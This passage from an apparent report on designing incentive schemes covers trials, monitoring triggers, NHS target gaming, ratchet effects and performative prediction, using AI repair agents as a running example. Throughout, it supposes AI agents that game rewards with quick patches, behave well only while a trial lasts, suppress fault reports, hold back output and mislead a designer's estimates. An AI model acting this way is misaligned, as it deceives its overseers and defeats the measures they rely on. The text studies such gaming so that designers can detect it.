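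Suppose S is 6 tasks a week. Detecting a difference of 8 tasks between 0% and 50% coverage takes about 9 pools at each level, or 18 in all. Detecting a difference of 4 tasks between 25% and 50% coverage takes 36 pools at each level. Halving the difference quadruples the number of pools needed, so a trial may detect displacement without showing how it varies with coverage.

Real trials can need far more. Jiang and colleagues analysed a trial of health insurance in 436 Indian villages, where 50%, 70% or 90% of households received an offer. They found no statistically significant spillovers. Using its data to plan a new trial, they calculated how many villages it would take to detect a change of 5 percentage points in hospital use:

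| Effect to detect | First survey | Final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, averaged over the three shares | 585 | 323 |
| Direct effect at each share | 803 | 400 |
| Spillover | 2,230 | 857 |

Measuring spillovers requires more villages, partly because the original trial assigned few villages to the middle share. The numbers for the first survey are higher because villages differed more from each other in that survey. Adding households to each village does little to reduce such differences.

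Unlike a government running a trial across towns, a software company can create more groups by copying its pool of agents. Eighteen pools of 20 would require 360 agents and enough separate work for all of them. But if all the agents run on one model, the company would learn only how that model responds, and would have to repeat the trial after switching to another.

### What a trial still cannot show

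Even a group with 100% coverage differs from full deployment. A permanent scheme may attract many newcomers who have little reason to join a small, temporary trial. Separate pools also have separate reviewers, so a trial wouldn't show whether a shared review team would be overloaded. In France, even the areas with full coverage offered help only to eligible graduates, so their results don't show what would happen if every job seeker got it.

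Thresholds make it risky to extend a trend beyond the coverage levels a trial has tested. If a new scheme led every agent it covered to write quick patches, a pool of 20 agents with 25% coverage would have five such agents, and the reviewers would keep up. At 50% coverage there would be ten, and the reviewers would skim. A company that had tested only lower coverage would have seen no sign of this. It can reduce the risk by raising coverage in steps and keeping some pools at the previous level for comparison.

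Slow adaptation is harder to observe. The French programme's benefits had disappeared by the 12-month survey, so a study that stopped at eight months would not have shown that they were temporary. AI agents may adapt within hours if they learn from their own records, but only after months if they depend on retraining. If a developer retrains its model every six months on whatever earned the most points, a three-month trial may end before the scheme has influenced the model.

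The people who run a scheme can also change how they run it after a trial. Gujarat's regulator, for example, dropped the rechecks after the experiment. Operators may also wait until a scheme is permanent before they invest in ways to exploit it, and agents that recognise a trial may behave well until it is over.

The repair company counts faults for 90 days after each job, so its trial needs to last at least that long. An eight-week trial would end before the count was complete for even the first day's work.

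## Monitoring and revising a scheme in use

Agents keep learning after a trial ends, so a scheme that worked at launch can fail later under the same rules. The designer's best way to notice this is to track the held-out measure, which for the repair pool is the 90-day fault count. If accepted fixes keep rising while the fault count stays level, the extra fixes are probably worth little.

The measure stays useful only if the company doesn't base pay on it, train agents on it or use it to pick which agents to copy. Even choosing between versions of the rules by their fault counts gradually makes the measure less useful, because some versions will have low counts by luck.

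### Deciding in advance what triggers a change

Manheim recommends setting a date for routine review and listing the events that would prompt an earlier one. It is better to do this before results arrive, because the people who run a scheme often have reasons to explain bad results away. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, recall that the officials who supervised Soviet factories depended on the same production figures as the factories did, and so tolerated or even encouraged gaming.

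A trigger has to balance false alarms against slow detection. Suppose the fixes made in a normal month lead to 100 fault reports on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and gaming raises the average to 125.

| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of detecting the gaming from one month's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 120 reports | 24% | 69% |
| More than 130 reports | 2% | 31% |

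The company can use both. At 120, engineers inspect a random sample of fixes, which does little harm if the alarm is false. At 130, the company switches to rules it has already prepared, such as a cap of two paid fixes a day per agent. The switch would reduce some agents' earnings, giving those agents a reason to suppress fault reports, so the reports should reach the company through a channel that agents can't edit.

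### Hospital targets in England

From 2001 to 2005, the English National Health Service (NHS) gave its organisations yearly ratings of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, many of them for waiting times, and the chief executive of a zero-star organisation could lose their job. One target was to deal with patients in emergency departments within four hours. Bevan and Hood compare the official figures with independent surveys of patients, which worked much like a held-out measure:

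| Share of patients dealt with in four hours | Start | 2004/05 |
|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 77% (2002) | 96% |
| Patient surveys | 69% (2002/03) | 77% |

The survey figure also rose, but by 8 percentage points rather than 19, so waits probably did get shorter. The size of the gap is uncertain, because patients may misremember how long they waited and the starting periods don't match exactly. Gaming probably explains some of the gap. Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering.

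The other UK countries had similar health services but no star ratings, so they can be compared with England. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had officially waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. The figure was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found the same pattern for ambulances. All four countries aimed to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes, but only England did. The ratings clearly had an effect, though these comparisons also rely on the organisations' own reports.

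The worst documented harm was a side effect of a large hospital's target for new eye patients. The hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood point out that a target met on paper is consistent with four quite different situations. Each calls for a different check:

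| What may have happened | How a designer could find out |
|---|---|
| Performance is good throughout | The checks below find nothing |
| Unmeasured work has got worse | Sample the work that the scheme doesn't reward |
| Agents met the target in a way that defeats its purpose | Compare the proxy with a held-out measure |
| Agents missed the target and hid it | Recheck the original records |

The government did not systematically audit the figures, so nobody knows how common each situation was. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed or misreported.

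### Other warning signs

A held-out measure often arrives late, so the designer also needs earlier signs of gaming. One is a cluster of readings that just meet a threshold. The frequency of ambulance response times normally falls smoothly after its peak, but some English services recorded a spike at 8 minutes and a gap just after it. Inspectors found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" their times.

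A designer can estimate the size of such a cluster from the counts on either side. Suppose 70 calls took between 6 and 7 minutes and 40 took between 9 and 10. A straight line between those counts predicts 60 calls between 7 and 8 minutes and 50 between 8 and 9. If the records show 85 and 25, about 25 calls have moved from just over the 8-minute limit to just under it. Crews may really have hurried to beat the limit, so the designer should check the original time stamps before accusing anyone.

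Classifications can also shift. Ambulance services logged anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls in the most urgent category, and differences between patients are unlikely to explain all of that variation.

New agents deserve attention if they arrive soon after a rule change, do only the task that the scheme overpays, or share an operator. The repair company could inspect a small sample of each new agent's work and compare what it is worth with what the agent earned for it.

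Falling variety in how agents work is another sign of gaming. To measure variety, the company can square the share of agents using each method, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. If 20 agents divide evenly among four methods, the result is 4. If 17 of them use one method and one agent uses each of the others, it falls to about 1.4. The agents may have found the best honest method, so the company should inspect some of the work to check. Even if the method is honest, agents that all rely on it will fail together if it stops working.

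### The ratchet effect

Once a designer starts revising the rules, agents take the next revision into account, which is a third-order effect. The ratchet effect is the best-known example. Suppose an agent can produce up to 20 units above a target each period. It earns 1 point for each extra unit and loses 0.3 points producing it. If the target stays fixed for five periods, the agent produces 20 extra units in each, or 100 in all, for a net gain of 70 points.

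Suppose the target rises permanently to the agent's best past output. However the agent spreads its work, it can't earn more than 20 points in total, because the company pays for each level of output only once. Increasing output gradually, from 4 extra units to 8, 12, 16 and 20, would earn those 20 points at a cost of 18. Producing 20 extra units once earns the same at a cost of 6, so the agent does that, and the company gets 20 extra units instead of 100.

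If the agent also loses a point for each unit it misses the target by, it waits until the last period to succeed, because any earlier success would raise the standard it must meet afterwards. Bevan and Hood quote a description of Soviet managers in the same position, in which a wise director would fulfil the plan by 105% but never by 125%. They also cite clear evidence of ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

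After the first period, the company has seen what the agent can do and may want to raise the target, because it could apparently get the same output for 20 points less. A promise to leave the target alone therefore needs backing, such as a fixed-term contract. The target doesn't have to stay fixed permanently. Over ten periods, the agent still produces 100 extra units if there is a single review halfway through, compared with 20 if the target can rise after every period.

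Another solution is to base each agent's target on what the others produce, so that its own output doesn't raise its target. This works badly if the agents coordinate, or are copies of one model that all hold back. A single fixed target for everyone also avoids the ratchet, but if agents earn nothing for exceeding it, the best ones have no reason to do more.

If the company announces a stricter rule a week before it takes effect, agents may rush to submit work under the old one. The company can avoid this by applying the new rule to everything submitted after the announcement and paying for earlier work on the old terms. If it cut payments for work already done, agents would trust its later promises less.

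### Refitting a rule to the data it produces

Designers often revise a rule by refitting it to recent data. But the rule has influenced those data, just as a forecast can influence the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of rule that a designer might aim for:

- A stable rule is one that the designer would choose again after seeing the data it produces.
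- A best rule is one that gives the best result once agents have responded to it.

In the earlier example of junk fixes, where a price of p attracted 2p² of them, the price that the company reached by repeatedly recounting the junk is stable, and the price that anticipated the junk is best. If newcomers responded four times as strongly, with 8p² junk fixes, recounting would never settle on a price. At a price of 2.5, the company would receive 50 junk fixes, enough to make a price of zero look best. At zero it would receive none, so it would go back to 2.5.

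| | Junk of 2p² | Junk of 8p² |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting to the latest data | Settles at 2.07, worth 34 | Alternates between 2.5 and 0, worth −56 on average |
| Stable price | 2.07, worth 34 | 1.55, worth 5 |
| Best price | 1.51, worth 41 | 0.88, worth 25 |

#### When refitting converges

Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for refitting to settle. Let ε be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the rule. Let γ describe how sharply the designer's loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the rule or the data change. If the loss is smooth and always curves upwards at least as sharply as γ, refitting converges to a single stable rule when

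ε < γ / β

After each refit, the distance from the stable rule is then at most εβ/γ times what it was before. If that fraction is one half, ten refits reduce the distance about a thousandfold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that there is no guarantee if any assumption fails.

Cutoffs are a common reason for failure. Some Wisconsin schools gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff, and students just below it were markedly more likely to graduate than those just above it. Moving such a cutoff slightly can change the data a great deal, and there may be no stable rule. The point at which the repair pool's reviewers start to skim is another threshold of this kind.

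*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a designer can get around this by choosing at random among several rules. The rules come from a learning method with no regret, the property that Zhang and colleagues assumed of agents. A random choice among all the rules the method has produced is approximately stable, however agents respond. In some cases, no fast method is known for finding a single stable rule.

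One simple method of this kind, under suitable conditions, is to refit to all the data so far rather than only the latest. In the second junk example, the price would then go from 2.5 to 0, 1.25, 1.46 and 1.51, approaching 1.55. The company would avoid the endless swings but still end up at a price worth 5 points when another was worth 25.

#### Why a stable rule may be a bad one

A stable rule can even be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the rule is a number θ and the data settle at a fixed multiple of θ. Suppose the multiple is 0.75, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the data. Refitting from θ = 1 then moves the rule to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually to 0, the stable rule. Each refit lowers the loss on the latest data, but the loss after the data respond rises from −0.25 to −0.14, −0.08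 and finally 0, the highest loss any rule can have here.

Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data change in response to the rule, then choosing the rule that does best given that response. The company did this when it anticipated the junk. The designer has to try several rules, because data from only one aren't enough to estimate the response (the Lucas critique).

The best rule isn't always desirable either. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a forecaster predicts the toss of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable rule predicts a 75% chance of heads, and the chance is 75%. The best rule predicts 83% when the chance is 77%. The overstated prediction makes the coin more predictable, which improves accuracy by more than the error reduces it. Hudson's scoring rules are meant to remove this incentive to steer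 outcomes.

### Learning about agents that may mislead

Several methods estimate agents' preferences while the scheme is running. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, a planner announces payments at the start of each season, watches how several agents behave, updates its estimates of their preferences, and sets the next season's payments as if those estimates were right. It also varies the payments slightly at random, because otherwise it might see too few different responses to learn from. These variations shrink over time. The planner's average loss compared with one who knew the agents' preferences goes to zero, and so does the average surplus or deficit in payments.

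The proof assumes that agents respond only to the current season's payments. An agent that understood the method might accept a loss now to influence its later payments. The agent facing a rising target did this when it held back.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, work out how much such behaviour can cost. Their model has one designer and one agent. The designer announces in advance how it will estimate the agent's private type, and sees the agent's actions with some noise. The agent can depart from its best immediate response to mislead the designer, but has a limited budget for doing so, which they measure by adding up the squares of its departures. Over T rounds, the designer's total loss in the worst case grows as follows:

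| Agent's total budget | Designer's total loss grows like | Designer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | log T | Goes to zero |
| √T | √T | Goes to zero |
| In proportion to T | T | Doesn't go to zero |

No learning rule in the broad class studied can improve on these rates, because if a designer could reliably tell two similar types of agent apart, one type would gain by imitating the other. A simple rule achieves the rates without needing the agent's budget as an input. It corrects past observations for the effect of the designer's own estimates and then averages them all, so a few misleading rounds have little influence on the average when the record is long.

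A little manipulation can help a designer with a poor learning rule. In one example, a designer who used only the latest observation estimated the agent's type at 46% of its true value on average. The agent wanted the estimate to be three times the true value. With a small manipulation budget, it raised the estimate to 48%, which was more accurate. Larger budgets made the designer worse off.

The model covers only one agent and a particular form of cost, but it suggests that better statistics won't protect a designer from an agent that can keep misleading the designer at little cost. With many agents, the designer can set each agent's terms using data from the others, though copies of the same AI model may all mislead the designer in the same way.

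### Secret, random and rotating measures

Designers can also make a scheme harder to game by leaving agents unsure of what it rewards. Manheim compares several ways to do this:

| Method | How it hinders gaming | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret measures | Agents can't aim at a measure they don't know | Agents infer the measure from who gets rewarded |
| Random measures or weights | Exploiting any one measure pays less on average | Rewards seem arbitrary, and agents bear more risk |
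| Rotating measures | Knowledge of an old loophole loses its value | Each new measure costs money and may have new flaws |
| Measures chosen afterwards | The designer can discard a measure that agents gamed | Feedback is late, and whoever chooses may play favourites |

Secrecy works best for measures that the designer uses once and then replaces, like exam questions. When the final measures are chosen afterwards, Manheim suggests announcing all the possible measures beforehand and letting an uninvolved third party decide which to drop or how to weight them.

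Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse random weights in a model where an agent works on two tasks and only the agent knows which one is easier for it. The designer wants a balance of both. If pay rises in proportion to results at known rates, no scheme gets both types of agent to work on both tasks, even if agents can choose from a menu of contracts. The designer may do better by announcing two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and choosing between them at random after the work is done.

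Suppose a repair agent has 10 hours. Closing a fault takes it 1 hour, and making a fix durable takes 1.25. After the work is done, the company tosses a coin to choose which task to reward, and awards 2 points per unit of that task. An agent that spends all its time closing faults gets 20 points or nothing, an average of 10. If it closes about 5.6 faults and makes 3.6 fixes durable, it gets about 11 or 7, an average of 9. An agent that dislikes risk enough will choose the second option, which is the best split if it values points by their square root. An agent that cares only about its average will only close faults, exactly as it would if the company awarded 1 point per unit of each task with certainty.

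People and firms also want higher pay to accept the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better than random weights if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if it dislikes risk too little to balance its work, or if the designer doesn't value balance enough. In their model, random weights can beat every transparent scheme when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when it strongly dislikes risk and the measures are accurate.

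These results don't carry over easily to AI agents in training. Most training methods raise the average reward, so randomizing the weights in the reward has much the same effect as fixing them at their average. Keeping the rule secret doesn't help much either, because an algorithm can push a model towards whatever earns reward even when the model has no access to the rule.

Random measurement can still save money. If the company measures one of five dimensions each month, chosen at random after the work is done, and pays five times the usual rate for it, the average incentive is the same as if it measured all five. Random backchecks of auditors rely on the same principle.

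Hiding the results as well as the measures could weaken a scheme. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin that published quality reports on some hospitals, sent reports privately to others and gave a third group nothing. Hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their share of patients didn't change, so concern for their reputation seems to have been enough to motivate them. A designer can publish overall results while keeping next year's measures secret, but publishing more detail makes those measures easier to guess.

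### Closing a scheme

Agents change their behavior in anticipation of a scheme's end. If the repair company returned all deposits on the last day, an agent could submit bad patches in the final weeks and leave before anyone noticed. The company should hold deposits and the last awards until the 90-day fault counts for the final fixes are complete.

The company also has to find out what would stop happening if it ended the payments. For the plants that burned waste gas for credits, a legal duty to destroy the gas needed to be in force before the credits ended. Likewise, the company needs another way to get faults fixed before it stops paying for fixes.

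Reducing payments gradually doesn't necessarily make closure safer. If the company halves the award for each accepted fix while the reviewers are skimming, quick patches still earn agents 20 points a day and thorough work only 10. The company learns more by closing one pool at a time, because it can compare the closed pool with pools that still receive payments. It can also reverse the change if working repairs fall.

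AI agents may keep the habits that the scheme rewarded after it ends. Ending the payments doesn't change a model's parameters, so a model that learned to write quick patches may keep writing them. The company can test the model on faults with known solutions and, if the habit remains, retrain it or return to a version from before the scheme.

Manheim suggests that a designer who drops a reward can often keep the measurement as feedback, for example to find people who do well and ask them to help those who struggle. But old measures tend to become targets again. A British reading test for six-year-olds, designed to identify children who needed help, soon became a way of grading schools and teachers. If the company keeps counting accepted fixes, it should state which decisions the count will no longer affect, and continue to record user-reported faults in case the count becomes a target again.
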